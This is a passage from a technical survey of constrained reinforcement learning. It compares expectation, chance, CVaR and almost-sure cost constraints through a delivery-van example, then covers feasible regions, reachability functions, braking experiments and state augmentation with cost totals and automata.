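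For the memoryless driver, the constraint is $p_1 p_2 \le 0.4$ and the reward is $2 + 2(p_1 + p_2)$. The reward is greatest, at 4.8, when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.4. Splitting the risk equally, with both probabilities at about 0.63, earns about 4.5.

The policy that earns 5.4 fails a CVaR limit of 2 on the worst 10% of runs, because wear is 4 in all of those runs. With $z = 0.2$, half of the worst 10% have wear of 4 and half have wear of 2, so the CVaR is 3. The driver can bring the CVaR down to 2 by setting $z$ to 0, which earns 5, or by going so slowly that any wear is rare, which earns at most 2.4.

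| Constraint on total wear | Best reward with memory | Best memoryless reward | Runs over 2 under these policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 2 | 6 | 6 | 25% |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding 2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 10% |
| CVaR of the worst 10% at most 2 | 5 | 4 | none |
| Never above 2 | 5 | 4 | none |

### Which limits imply which

For the same limit $d$, the almost-sure constraint implies all the others. A CVaR constraint on the worst fraction $q$ implies the expectation constraint, because the average of the worst runs is at least as high as the average of all runs. It also implies a chance constraint with $\delta = q$, because if more than a fraction $q$ of runs exceeded $d$, every run in the worst fraction $q$ would exceed $d$, and so would their average.

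A policy can satisfy a CVaR constraint even when some of its runs exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and, of the ten worst runs out of 100, nine have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 60. Their average is 24, so the constraint holds. At $q = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average cost, and as $q$ approaches zero, it approaches the highest cost that can occur.

Expectation and chance constraints do not imply each other at the same $d$. Going fast twice meets the expectation limit but fails the 10% chance constraint, while a policy that meets a 10% chance constraint may cost a million in one run out of ten. A designer can convert one into the other by changing the limit. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

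$$P^\pi(G(\tau) \ge d) \le \frac{E^\pi[G(\tau)]}{d},$$

so an expected cost of at most $\delta d$ guarantees the chance constraint. For the van, expected wear of at most 0.2 guarantees a chance of at most 10%, but it limits the reward to 2.4 instead of 5.4. In the other direction, if no run can cost more than $G_{\max}$, the chance constraint keeps the average cost to at most $d + \delta(G_{\max} - d)$, or 2.2 for the van.

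Tangri and Calliess use the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance constraint holds if $\mu \le d$ and

$$\left(\frac{1}{\delta} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (d - \mu)^2.$$

This works for any cost distribution, but it rejects many safe policies. For example, the driver who earns 5 by reading the gauge fails even though wear never exceeds 2. Wear is 0 in a quarter of runs and 2 in the rest, so the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. With $\delta = 0.1$, the left side is 6.75, which exceeds the right side of 0.25.

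An expectation constraint is as strict as an almost-sure one when its limit equals the lowest possible cost. Liu and colleagues note that such a limit is a hard constraint, because no run can fall below it to offset another that exceeds it. For example, if each visit to a dangerous state costs 1 and the limit is 0, a standard CMDP can express "never visit this state" exactly.

### Rare violations and the case for averages

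When the limit on average cost is above zero, low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of 25, in which 90 of 100 runs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each. The average is 10, which is within the limit, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 100. Rarer violations can be even larger under the same limit, since one run in a thousand can have a cost of 25,000 if the rest have zero cost.

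Trained agents show the same pattern. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with the same limit of 25. On one navigation task, policies trained with the constrained policy optimisation method of Achiam and colleagues had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, including this one, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In the other eight, the average cost over all runs also exceeded the limit, so those results reflect both the policies' failure to meet the expectation constraint and the high-cost runs that the constraint permits.

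Moghimi and Ávila Pires provide a cleaner comparison. In the driving task from the background section, their agent trained on average cost met the limit of 25 with an average of 24.4, but 36% of its runs exceeded the limit, and those runs had an average cost of 46. Trained on expected excess instead, the agent exceeded the limit in 9% of runs and earned only about 2% less reward. Even this agent did not reach zero expected excess, which would require the cost to stay within the limit almost surely.

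Whether a constraint should limit the average depends on the cost. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) objects that a limit on expected cost does not directly express whether an agent stays within budget on an individual request. A customer whose request goes over budget gains nothing when another customer's request stays under it. For other costs, limiting the average is appropriate. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle with an anytime constraint on fuel, a chance constraint on wear and an expectation constraint on carbon dioxide. Running out of fuel ends the journey, but a fleet's effect on the climate depends on its total emissions, so a low-emission trip offsets a high-emission one.

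Problems with expectation constraints are also much easier to solve. When the cost is a sum of per-step terms, its expected value is linear in the visit counts, so a linear program can find an optimal memoryless policy in polynomial time. Finding the best policy under a chance or almost-sure constraint is NP-hard in general. For the van, the best reward under an expectation limit of $d$ is $2 + 2d$ for any $d$ from 0 to 2, so tightening the limit slightly lowers the best reward only a little.

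Much of this advantage disappears when $G$ is an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory, because its expected value is then linear only in the probabilities of whole trajectories, and there are usually too many trajectories to list.

### Policy class, starting states and horizon

McMahan includes the class of allowed policies in the problem definition because the same limits may be achievable in one class but not in another. Suppose the delivery company requires an expected reward of at least 4.5 and never allows wear above 2. A driver who reads the gauge can meet both requirements, but no memoryless driver can. If the company instead requires an expected reward of 5.2 and accepts a 10% chance of excess wear, the driver must also randomise. A deterministic driver who starts fast, and goes fast again even if the first stretch caused wear, will exceed the limit in a quarter of runs, while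 one who never takes that risk earns at most 5.

Randomisation is never necessary under almost-sure or anytime constraints. McMahan and Zhu prove that for any randomised policy, some deterministic policy with memory achieves at least as much reward and stays within the same anytime limit. They also prove that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy under an anytime constraint, even with one state, two actions and two steps, which is the size of the delivery problem.

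Suppose we change the delivery so that the first step earns nothing and causes wear of 0 or 2, whatever the driver does. At the second step, going fast earns $R$ and going slow earns nothing. A driver who reads the gauge can go fast in half of the runs and earn $R/2$ on average. A memoryless driver must always go slow and earns nothing, however large $R$ is.

Feasibility under an expectation constraint also depends on how often each starting state occurs. Suppose the limit on average wear is 2, and a policy causes average wear of 1 on days that start on smooth roads and 3 on days that start on rough ones. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average is 2 and the policy is feasible. If rough days become slightly more common, the policy becomes infeasible even though the van drives the same way. Feasibility under an almost-sure constraint depends on which starting states can occur,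 but not on how often they do.

A longer horizon can have the same effect. If the delivery has a third step, always driving fast gives an expected wear of 3, and the chance of exceeding 2 rises from one quarter to one half. A driver who goes fast only while the gauge reads 0 stays within the limit for any number of steps.

Discounting can make an infeasible policy appear feasible. With a discount factor of 0.5, three fast steps have an expected discounted wear of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75$, which is under the limit even though the van's actual expected wear is 3. This matters in practice because the algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested learn value estimates from discounted costs but are evaluated on total undiscounted costs.

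### Nearly feasible policies

McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime constraint, a tiny change in the limit can cause a large change in the best reward. In the van example, lowering the almost-sure limit from 2 to 1.99 reduces the best reward from 5 to 2, because a single step that causes wear now breaks the constraint and the driver must go slow throughout.

Theorists often accept a small violation in exchange for an efficient algorithm. McMahan's bicriteria definition measures the loss of reward and the violation separately. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $V^*$ the best expected reward of any feasible policy, and $C^\pi$ the quantity that the constraint limits to $d$. Then $\pi$ is an $(\alpha, \beta)$ approximation if

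$$V^\pi \ge V^* - \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad C^\pi \le d + \beta.$$

With the limit at 1.99, the driver who reads the gauge exceeds it by at most 0.01, so the policy is a $(0, 0.01)$ approximation. The policy earns 5 although $V^*$ is 2, because $V^*$ is defined only over policies that obey the exact limit. For problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints, McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy that earns at least $V^*$ and exceeds the limits by at most a chosen $\epsilon$. The algorithm covers expectation, chance and almost-sure constraints, and their anytime versions.

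What the tolerance means depends on the constraint. For an expectation or almost-sure constraint, it is an amount of cost. For chance constraints, McMahan also states a version that relaxes both the limit and the probability:

$$P^\pi(G(\tau) > d + \epsilon) \le \delta + \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a 10% chance of exceeding 2 becomes a 15% chance of exceeding 2.05. A designer who cannot accept any excess can aim for $d - \beta$, so that the policy stays within $d$ despite the error. The reward guarantee is then relative to the best policy under the tighter limit. For the van, tightening the limit by 0.01 lowers that guarantee from 5 to 2.

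### Infeasible policies and infeasible problems

A policy is infeasible if it breaks the constraints, and a problem is infeasible if every policy in the allowed class breaks them. Going fast twice is an infeasible policy under the almost-sure limit, but the problem is feasible because the driver can go slow. If the van starts the day with wear of 3 and the limit is 2, the problem is infeasible because the driver cannot reduce wear. Constraints can also be achievable separately but not together. For example, the driver can keep wear from ever exceeding 2 or earn at least 5.5 on average, but cannot do both.

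By convention, McMahan and Zhu set the best reward of an infeasible problem to $-\infty$. McMahan requires a bicriteria algorithm either to return an $(\alpha, \beta)$ approximation or to report correctly that the problem is infeasible. A report of infeasibility is therefore conclusive, but a returned policy does not prove that the problem is feasible. For example, if the van starts with wear of 2.01, no policy meets the limit, but going slow twice exceeds it by only 0.01, so an algorithm with $\beta = 0.01$ may return that policy.

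Failed training is weaker evidence that no feasible policy exists. Tetteh and Fleming compared 17 policies on one navigation task, including one trained without constraints, and none brought the average cost of its worst tenth of trajectories down to 25. Stronger penalties reduced the reward almost to zero, but the policies still violated the constraint. A feasible policy may still exist that the tested methods did not find.

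Even a single training update can have no feasible solution. Tangri and Calliess's method changes the policy only slightly at each update, so sometimes no policy it can reach in that update satisfies the estimated constraints. The algorithm then stops optimizing reward for that update. If it cannot bring the average cost within the limit in one update, it reduces the average as far as it can. Otherwise it moves the policy toward satisfying the constraint that combines mean and variance. Several such updates may lead to a feasible policy that one update could not reach.

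## Feasible states, and what happens after the checked steps

The delivery ended after two steps, so the driver could consider every remaining step before acting. In longer tasks, algorithms often check only the next few steps. A policy that passes the check may still lead to a state where every action ends in a violation.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this problem in a simpler setting than the van's. The state and action determine the next state exactly, and the constraint is $h(x_t) \le 0$ for every state $x_t$ in a run that never ends. In their main example, a car must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Its state consists of the distance $d$ to the obstacle and the speed $v$. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the brakes can slow the car by up to 10 metres per second every second:

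$$d_{t+1} = d_t - 0.1\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,a_t, \qquad -10 \le a_t \le 0.$$

The distance $d$ must never fall below zero, so $h = -d$. Under full braking from 10 metres per second, the car travels $0.1 \times (10 + 9 + \ldots + 1) = 5.5$ metres before it stops. If it starts braking 3 metres from the obstacle, it passes a three-step check with 0.3 metres left, then hits the obstacle on the fourth step.

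### Two constraints and four regions

Yang and colleagues call the requirement on the actual run the real-time constraint. Because it covers infinitely many steps, an algorithm usually works with a substitute, the virtual-time constraint, which covers a finite number of predicted steps:

$$g(x_{i|t}) \le 0, \qquad i = 0, 1, \ldots, n,$$

where $x_{i|t}$ is the state predicted for $i$ steps after time $t$. The designer chooses $g$ and $n$, provided that any state that passes at $i = 0$ also satisfies the real constraint at that moment. The simplest choice, a pointwise constraint, uses $h$ itself for $n$ steps.

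A policy is initially feasible in a state if it passes this check from there, and a state is initially feasible if some policy passes. A policy is endlessly feasible in a state if it passes there and in every state it later reaches. A state is endlessly feasible if the run stays among initially feasible states no matter which passing policy the agent follows at each step. This is a strong requirement, but it lets the designer change the reward, and with it the agent's choice among passing policies, without making the state unsafe.

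These definitions give four feasible regions:

| Region | States in the region |
|---|---|
| $I$ | Some policy passes the check |
| $I(\pi)$ | Policy $\pi$ passes the check |
| $E$ | Some policy passes, and any sequence of passing policies leads only to states where some policy passes |
| $E(\pi)$ | Policy $\pi$ passes, and passes again in every state it later reaches |

Two more sets help to compare them. Let $C$ be the states that satisfy $h(x) \le 0$ now, and $E^*$ the states from which some policy can satisfy it forever. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives two other names for $E^*$, the viability kernel and the maximal safe set. Yang and colleagues define it as the union of $E$ over all possible checks and prove that the two definitions agree. They then prove four relationships:

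$$E \subseteq I \subseteq C, \qquad E(\pi) \subseteq I(\pi) \subseteq I, \qquad E(\pi) \subseteq E^*,$$
$$\text{and if } I(\pi) = I, \text{ then } E \subseteq E(\pi).$$

The first chain holds because endless feasibility includes initial feasibility, and passing the check implies that the current state is safe. The second holds because a policy that always passes also passes now, and if $\pi$ passes then some policy does. The third relationship holds because every state in a run of $\pi$ from any state in $E(\pi)$ passes the check and is therefore safe, so $\pi$ itself satisfies the real constraint forever.

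For the last relationship, suppose $\pi$ passes wherever any policy can, and the agent starts in $E$. Since $\pi$ passes there, the agent may follow it, so the next state is in $I$. By assumption $\pi$ passes there too, and the argument repeats at every later step.

An optimal solution to the finite-step problem meets the condition $I(\pi) = I$, because it passes the finite-step check wherever a solution exists. Its endlessly feasible region therefore contains $E$ and lies within $E^*$. Earlier feasibility theory came from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. That theory covered only policies that solve the planning problem, which a reinforcement learning policy may not do, especially early in training. For example, a policy that never brakes passes a two-step check whenever the obstacle is far enough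 away, but its endlessly feasible region contains only states in which the car is already stationary.

### Why a weaker check gives a smaller region

At 10 metres per second, a car under full braking travels 1.9 metres in two steps. Under a two-step pointwise constraint, every state at that speed with at least 1.9 metres of clearance is therefore initially feasible. But none of these states is endlessly feasible, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away. The check allows the car to coast until it is less than 3 metres from the obstacle and can no longer stop.

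Checking eleven steps solves the problem at 10 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes ten steps, so the check covers any first action followed by a full stop. $I$, $E$ and $E^*$ then all require the same 5.5 metres of clearance.

Yang and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose every policy that passes check 2 also passes check 1, and every policy that satisfies the real constraint forever passes both. Then

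$$E_1 \subseteq E_2 \subseteq E^* \subseteq I_2 \subseteq I_1.$$

The weaker check 1 makes more states initially feasible because it is easier to pass, but it makes fewer states endlessly feasible because every state in $E_1$ is also in $E_2$. From any state in $E_1$, some policy can keep the run safe forever. That policy also passes check 2, so the state is in $I_2$. Any policy that passes check 2 also passes check 1, so following it from a state in $E_1$ leads to another state in $E_1$, which is therefore also in $I_2$. The same argument applies at every later step, so the starting state belongs to $E_2$.

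This ordering applies only to checks no stricter than the real constraint. Tightening a stricter check still shrinks $I$, but $E$ may grow or shrink. The theorem also does not rank the regions of particular controllers. A controller that brakes early for comfort may be safe in many states outside $E$.

### The braking experiment

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas with a predictive controller and with policies trained by reinforcement learning. The reward penalised the square of the braking force, which favoured gentle braking in both cases. They mapped the feasible regions by running the car from many combinations of distance and speed. They plot the regions but do not report their areas.

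With a two-step pointwise constraint, the predictive controller crashed from some states in which full braking would have stopped the car. As the horizon lengthened, its initially feasible region shrank and its endlessly feasible region grew. At ten steps, both almost matched $E^*$. In one run with a five-step horizon, the controller's early plans satisfied the constraint for all five steps but left too much braking for later. By the fourth step it was braking as hard as it could, but a crash was already unavoidable.

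A constraint can also be too strict. A control barrier function $B$ marks a region by $B(x) \le 0$ and limits how quickly its value may rise, so that the state stays inside. In the experiment,

$$B(x) = -d + k v^2, \qquad B(x_{1|t}) \le 0.9\,B(x_{0|t}).$$

A car at 10 metres per second needs 50 metres of clearance to be in the region when $k = 0.5$, but only 5 metres, its stopping distance under continuous full braking, when $k = 0.05$. The stricter function excluded many states from which the car could have stopped, and it made the controller brake at once even in states it allowed. In a second experiment, where a unicycle had to avoid a round obstacle, some runs that started outside the barrier's region still avoided it, so a state that fails a strict check is not necessarily unsafe.

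Insufficient training caused failures even with a well-designed constraint. After 50 training steps, one policy passed the check in its first state but failed it in the next. The car had not yet hit anything, but it could no longer stop, and it later crashed. After 10,000 training steps, the policy stayed within the feasible region in the same example. Under a ten-step pointwise constraint, the learned policy's feasible regions also grew during training and ended close to those of the predictive controller.

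### Folding the future into one number

A designer can avoid a long horizon by checking whether the next state is in $E^*$. If it is, some policy can keep the rest of the run safe. This check requires a feasibility function, which is zero or negative exactly when the state is in $E^*$. Barrier functions are one kind, and another kind combines the constraints at all future steps into a single value.

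Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses the worst value of $h$ over the whole future run:

$$F^\pi(x) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Under full braking from 10 metres per second, a car that starts 8 metres away stops with 2.5 metres to spare, so $F = -2.5$. If it starts 3 metres away, $h$ is $-3$ at first, but $F$ is $+2.5$ because the car would need another 2.5 metres to stop. Since the worst value occurs either now or later, the function satisfies

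$$F^\pi(x) = \max\{h(x),\, F^\pi(x')\}, \qquad F^*(x) = \max\{h(x),\, \min_u F^*(x'_u)\}.$$

Here $x'$ is the next state under $\pi$, and $x'_u$ is the next state after action $u$. The second equation describes the safest possible behaviour. $F^*(x) \le 0$ exactly when $x \in E^*$.

An algorithm can require $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ for the policy it is training, which makes $I$, $E$ and $E^*$ equal. It can instead use an earlier policy's function and require that function to be at most zero at the current and next states. The new policy may then take any action after which the earlier policy could still keep the run safe. The resulting region may be smaller than $E^*$, but repeating the process with better policies can enlarge it. In the braking experiment, Yang and colleagues used full braking as the earlier policy. The controller could brake later than under the barrier constraint with $k = 0.05$,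 although both constraints gave the same region.

### Limits of computed and learned regions

Standard solvers compute the reachability function on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the braking task has 10,000 grid points, while a drone with six state variables has a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes that a robot exploring an unknown area would strictly need a new solution whenever its sensors revealed something new. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) points out that sets calculated over a finite horizon guarantee safety only for that horizon, which leaves the original problem of what happens afterward.

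Neural networks can approximate the function in larger problems, but approximation errors may put unsafe states inside the learned region. Yang and colleagues report that formally verifying the networks can restore guarantees, but often requires too much computation as problems grow.

Learning methods also commonly add a discount factor so that repeated updates converge:

$$F^\pi(x) = (1-\gamma)\,h(x) + \gamma \max\{h(x),\, F^\pi(x')\}.$$

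As with discounted total costs, this can make something infeasible look feasible. Suppose $h$ stays at $-4$ for $k$ steps, then rises to $1$ and stays there. The true worst value is $1$, but the discounted value at the start is $-4 + 5\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative when the violation is at least 23 steps away, so the state looks feasible. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same weakness in some discounted methods, whose feasibility threshold does not exactly match lasting safety.

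A feasibility formula can be exact for dynamics that differ slightly from the simulated ones. For braking, Yang and colleagues use $F(x) = -d + v^2/20$, where $d$ is the distance left and $v$ is the speed. This formula assumes that speed falls continuously. With 5 metres left at 10 metres per second, $F = 0$, so the state counts as feasible. But after one simulated 0.1-second step of full braking, the car has 4 metres left at 9 metres per second, which gives $F = 0.05$ and counts as infeasible. With steps of that length, the car needs 5.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, not 5.

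### Learning a policy and its region together

Earlier work on learned reachability produced only the safest policy, which might brake hard even with plenty of room. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) added a reward. Its method maximises reward from starting states in the largest feasible region, subject to $F^\pi(x) \le 0$ at each of these states. From other starting states, where a violation is inevitable, it only tries to reduce the worst violation. The algorithm does not know the largest feasible region in advance, so it learns a separate penalty weight for each state, and the weight becomes very large where the constraint cannot be met.

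In a simulated task, a drone had to follow a circular path that extended beyond its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. The trained policy stayed within the range and followed the circle closely where it could. A policy trained with a barrier function also stayed within the range, but moved only horizontally. Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions and certain other conditions hold, but their neural-network version does not fully meet those other conditions. The method caused more violations early in training because it explored the edge of the feasible region.

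Later methods use the distinction between a policy's own region and the largest one. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) restricts the policy to actions that keep the next state in the largest region. If the region is exact, the run never leaves it, but the paper cautions that its learned approximation of it does not by itself guarantee safety.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, focus on the current policy's region. They define its feasible set as the states from which the policy stays safe forever with probability one. To measure how far a state is from this set, they give each state an unsafety score $s(x)$, which is zero if the state is safe and approaches 1 as the violation grows. The scores combine into a long-term risk:

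$$F^\pi(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,(1 - s(x))\,E^\pi[F^\pi(x')].$$

This risk is zero exactly on the policy's feasible set. If every violation scored 1 and the first occurred after $N$ steps, the risk would be $\gamma^N$, so even a distant violation produces a small positive risk. The practical version uses a smooth approximation that gives even safe states a slightly positive score, so Hao and colleagues replace the zero threshold with a small positive one.

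At each update, the method calculates one direction that increases reward and another that reduces risk. If they conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other, then combines what remains. For example, if the reward direction is $(1, 0)$ and the risk-reducing direction is $(-1, 1)$, the adjusted directions are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$. Any combination of these with positive weights makes progress on both goals, and the combinations form the cone in the method's name. Hao and colleagues prove that, when the directions conflict, both objectives are smooth and the directions are exact, a sufficiently small update increases reward and reduces average risk. In practice, however, the algorithm estimates the directions from samples. Lower average risk also does not mean zero risk from every starting state.

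In a version of the braking task with 15 starting states, the method stopped the car safely from all 15, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimisation was also safe from all 15, but its cost was 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods each failed from at least one starting state. The learned boundary was close to the true one over most of the state space, with larger errors in states that the agent had rarely visited. On four harder simulated navigation tasks, the cone-constrained method's average violation rate near the end of training ranged from 0.30% to 4.91%, which is low compared with most of the alternatives.

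Yu et al. and Hao et al. both call a policy feasible if its feasible set contains at least one state. By that definition, the policy that never brakes is feasible, because a parked car stays parked and that state is therefore in the set. A useful claim of feasibility also requires showing that the starting states belong to the set.

### Regions over states with memory

When the constraint is on a trajectory function, the given state may not determine whether the agent can still satisfy it. Suppose a robot must never visit C after B, and it is on a one-way slope that leads to C. It will inevitably break the rule if it has already visited B, but from the same position it can still obey the rule if it hasn't. The feasible region must therefore be a set of pairs $(s, z)$, where $s$ is the given state and $z$ is a memory of the relevant past.

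One such memory is the remaining budget, $\eta$. Yu and colleagues set $h = -\eta$, so that their method for state constraints also covers limits on a running total. For the van, the memory is the wear so far, $w$, and $h = w - 2$. Since wear is random, an almost-sure limit requires the worst possible outcome of each action:

$$F^*_t(w) = \max\{w - 2,\; \min_a \max_{w'} F^*_{t+1}(w')\}, \qquad F^*_2(w) = w - 2,$$

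where $w'$ ranges over the wear that could follow action $a$. With one step left and wear of 2, going slow gives a value of 0 and going fast gives 2, which reproduces the rule of the driver who reads the gauge.

Now suppose that going slow always adds 1 unit of wear. A one-step check would allow the driver to start fast, because wear could not exceed 2 after that step. But if wear reached 2, even going slow on the next step would break the limit. With one step left, the feasible region is wear of 1 or less, so the driver must start slow. In a finite run, "endless" feasibility means feasibility until the last step, and the feasible region depends on how many steps remain.

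If a classifier judges the whole recording, the region may have to consist of complete histories. A set of safe states is also not enough for constraints that tolerate some violations. In the original delivery example with a 10% chance constraint, whether the driver may risk going fast with wear of 2 depends on how much of the 10% allowance other runs use.

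## Adding memory to the state

Under the almost-sure limit, the van driver needs only one number from the past, the wear so far. State augmentation extends this idea to any trajectory function by adding to the state a summary $z_t$ that contains everything about earlier steps that can still affect the score.

The summary must meet two conditions. The agent must be able to update it from the latest step alone, and its final value must determine the score:

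$$z_{t+1} = u_t(z_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad F(\tau) = f(z_H).$$

If the dynamics are Markov, the pair $(s_t, z_t)$ is Markov too. Given the pair and the action, the environment draws the next state, and the update rule then fixes the next summary. Suppose two histories lead to the same pair. Any plan for the remaining steps then gives both histories the same chance of every final score, so the agent loses nothing by treating them alike. Backward induction over the pairs finds the best policy:

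$$V_H(s, z) = f(z), \qquad V_t(s, z) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}\big(s', u_t(z, s, a, s')\big).$$

If costs are random, the update also uses the observed cost. If the objective and the constraint need different summaries, the state includes both. The full history always meets the two conditions, so the practical problem is to find a summary that takes far fewer values.

### Turning a score into per-step rewards

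Standard algorithms expect a reward at every step. The simplest way to supply one is to pay nothing until the end of the run and then pay $f(z_H)$. Alternatively, the designer can use the telescoping rewards described earlier, with the summary in place of the full history. Given a provisional score $\Phi_t(z)$ for unfinished runs, with $\Phi_H = f$, the payments are

$$r_t = \Phi_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(z_t), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t = F(\tau) - \Phi_0(z_0).$$

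The agent cannot influence $\Phi_0(z_0)$, so both schemes rank policies identically. They can still differ greatly in how fast an agent learns, because a single reward at the end does not show which steps contributed to it.

Rewarding the agent at each step with the change in a provisional score can also reduce how much it must remember. For an ordinary sum of rewards, the natural provisional score is the total so far, which changes at each step by that step's reward. That reward depends only on the current state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember the total.

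With discounting, the successive differences $\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ no longer cancel. Using $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$ at each step restores the cancellation, and the discounted total becomes $\gamma^H F(\tau) - \Phi_0(z_0)$. Anytime constraints limit the accumulated cost at every step, so if a designer spreads a trajectory's cost over its steps, the choice of provisional score $\Phi_t$ changes the constraint itself.

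The same construction turns $G(\tau)$ into per-step costs on the enlarged state. A limit on the average of $G$ is then an ordinary CMDP constraint, so some optimal policy depends only on the step number and the pair $(s, z)$, and a linear program can find it. This also covers chance constraints, which limit the average of an indicator. For the van, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any step that takes total wear above 2. With a 10% limit, the linear program returns the randomised policy from the earlier example, which earns 5.4. The time needed to solve the program depends on the number of pairs.

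### Accumulated cost

For a limit on total cost, the summary is the cost so far. With an almost-sure limit of 2, the van's dynamic program has three entries and assigns a value of $-\infty$ to any action that might break the limit.

| Step | Wear so far | Value of going fast | Value of going slow | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | 3 | 1 | fast |
| Second | 2 | $-\infty$ | 1 | slow |
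| First | 0 | $3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5$ | $1 + 3 = 4$ | fast |

McMahan and Zhu prove that this approach solves any anytime-constrained problem with finitely many states, actions and possible costs. Their algorithm first works forwards from a total cost of zero to list every pair of state and total cost that the agent might reach, allowing only actions that cannot push the total over the limit at that step. A standard backward pass then finds the best policy.

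The forward pass checks only one step ahead, so its list can include dead ends. In the earlier variant where slow driving adds 1 unit of wear, starting fast can lead to a pair with wear of 2 and no safe action left. The backward pass gives that pair a value of $-\infty$, which rules out starting fast. If every state has a zero-cost action, there are no dead ends and the list contains exactly the pairs that feasible policies can reach.

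Planning takes time proportional to $HS^2AnD$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n$ is the largest number of different costs that one action can have, and $D$ is the largest number of distinct totals possible at any one step. If every cost is a whole number from 0 to 255 and a run has 100 steps, $D$ is at most 25,501. But if the agent can choose whether to incur a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and so on, every set of choices has a different total, and $D$ can reach $2^H$. With several constraints, $D$ counts combinations of totals.

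McMahan and Zhu reduce this number by rounding each cost down to a multiple of $\epsilon/H$. Every feasible policy remains feasible after rounding, so the best policy for the rounded problem earns at least as much as the best feasible policy for the original. Rounding removes less than $\epsilon/H$ of cost per step, so the true total never exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$. The method takes polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and the largest single cost is not too large. McMahan and Zhu show that without some bound on costs, even the approximate problem is NP-hard.

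They tested both versions on randomly generated problems with one state and two actions. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded method took about two seconds for 100 steps when it was allowed to exceed the budget by 10%. They also ran the rounded method with a reduced budget, which guarantees that the policy stays within the original one. It earned similar rewards with either budget, even in the trials where the rewards differed most, so the extra allowance added little reward on these problems. It can add more on others, since the van's reward drops sharply when its limit falls to 1.99.

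### Automata for ordering rules

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of internal states and a rule for moving between them as events occur. It can serve as the memory for a temporal-logic formula. For the earlier rule "visit A before B, and never visit C after B", the automaton moves between the four memory states already described:

| Automaton state | On visiting A | On visiting B | On visiting C |
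|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A only | broken | start |
| A only | A only | A then B | A only |
| A then B | A then B | A then B | broken |
| Broken | broken | broken | broken |

A run satisfies the formula if it ends in "A only" or "A then B". A run that never visits A fails, because the formula requires a visit to A.

To combine the automaton with the environment, let $L(s')$ be the event that occurs on reaching $s'$, and let $\delta(q, L(s'))$ be the automaton's next state. The combined process, called a product, has transition probabilities

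$$p_t\big((s', q') \mid (s, q), a\big) = \begin{cases} p_t(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of each successful run, or give a reward at each step equal to the change in a provisional score. If the score is 1 in the two successful states and 0 elsewhere, the agent receives 1 when it first reaches A and loses it if it visits C after B. The total reward for the run A, B, C is therefore $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

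The product has $S \times Q$ states, where $Q$ is the number of automaton states. A robot on a grid of 100 squares needs 400 states for this rule, however long it runs. Other rules need much larger automata. Visiting ten places in any order takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ automaton states, while visiting them in a fixed order takes only 11, one for each number of places visited so far. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

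### One flag for safety, and two for reaching a goal safely

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. The only memory it needs is a flag that switches from 0 to 1 on the first unsafe visit and then stays at 1. If the designer adds 1 to a total only when the flag switches, rather than at every unsafe step, the expected total is exactly the probability that the run is ever unsafe. The earlier policy with 20 unsafe steps in 1% of its runs now has an expected total of 0.01.

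The flag only doubles the number of states, so a linear program can find the best randomised policy in polynomial time. Chance constraints on accumulated cost are harder because they may require the agent to distinguish exponentially many totals.

Under a reach-avoid requirement, the agent must reach a goal without first entering an unsafe state. The memory has three values: still going, succeeded and failed. If each run ends with a penalty of 0 for success and 1 otherwise, then "reach the charger with at least 95% probability, without hitting a wall on the way" becomes a limit of 0.05 on the expected penalty.

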